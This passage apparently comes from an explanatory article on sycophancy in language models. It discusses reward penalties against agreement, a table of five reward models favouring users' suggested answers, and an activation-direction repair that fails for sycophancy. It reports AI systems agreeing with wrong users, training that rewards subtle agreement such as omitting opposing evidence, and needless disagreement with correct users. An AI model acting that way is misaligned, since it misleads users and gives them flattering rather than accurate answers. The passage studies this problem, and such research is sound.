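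A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also describe a weaker protection, a single penalty for all prompts that keeps the average rate of agreement from rising. In the earlier example, where agreement earned the higher reward on 35% of prompts, training still lowered the overall rate of agreement to 39%. The single penalty would therefore be zero, and the model would keep agreeing 88% of the time on those prompts. Separate penalties would lower the overall rate to 25%.

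A single penalty of this kind also cannot remove sycophancy that was there before raters got involved. In the three models that Yang and colleagues followed, returning to the level before raters got involved would remove at most about 8% of their sycophancy.

The developer also has to know when a user is wrong, and often nobody does. Suppose a developer applied the 0.2 penalty to every prompt. On prompts where the user is right and raters prefer the answer that says so 55% of the time, the penalty would cut the trained model's rate of right answers from 88% to 50%.

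Even detecting agreement is difficult. If the detection program misses indirect forms, such as omitting opposing evidence, training will favour them. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward and then picking the highest-scoring answer. Nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty keeps more of the benefits of training than a cruder one would.

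Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, show how hard it is to separate bad agreement from good. They tested five reward models on questions for which each model gave the right answer the highest score, then added a user's suggested answer to the question. The table shows how often each model favoured the user's answer.

| Reward model | User was wrong | User was right |
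|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Ideally, the first column would be all zeros and the second all 100%. The second column already shows some needless disagreement, since Skywork-Llama-8B turned against a correct answer 11% of the time after the user suggested it.

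Fein and colleagues tried to repair the reward models without retraining them. For each bias, they compared a reward model's internal activity on answers with and without the unwanted feature, and took the average difference as a direction $p$ (scaled to length one). They then removed that direction from the activity $h$ before the model calculated its score:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

The repair worked well for some biases. For example, the reward models had penalised answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", even when the answers were correct, and the repair reduced this penalty.

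This method did not work for sycophancy, because Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems. The same signal inside the reward model seems to drive both kinds of agreement. Similarly, the weights that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad removed also helped models accept reliable sources.

Developers have overcorrected a reward before. Older reward models tended to score long answers higher, so developers chose training data to remove that bias. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models are biased toward short answers, and sometimes score a short wrong answer to a school mathematics problem above a long correct one.
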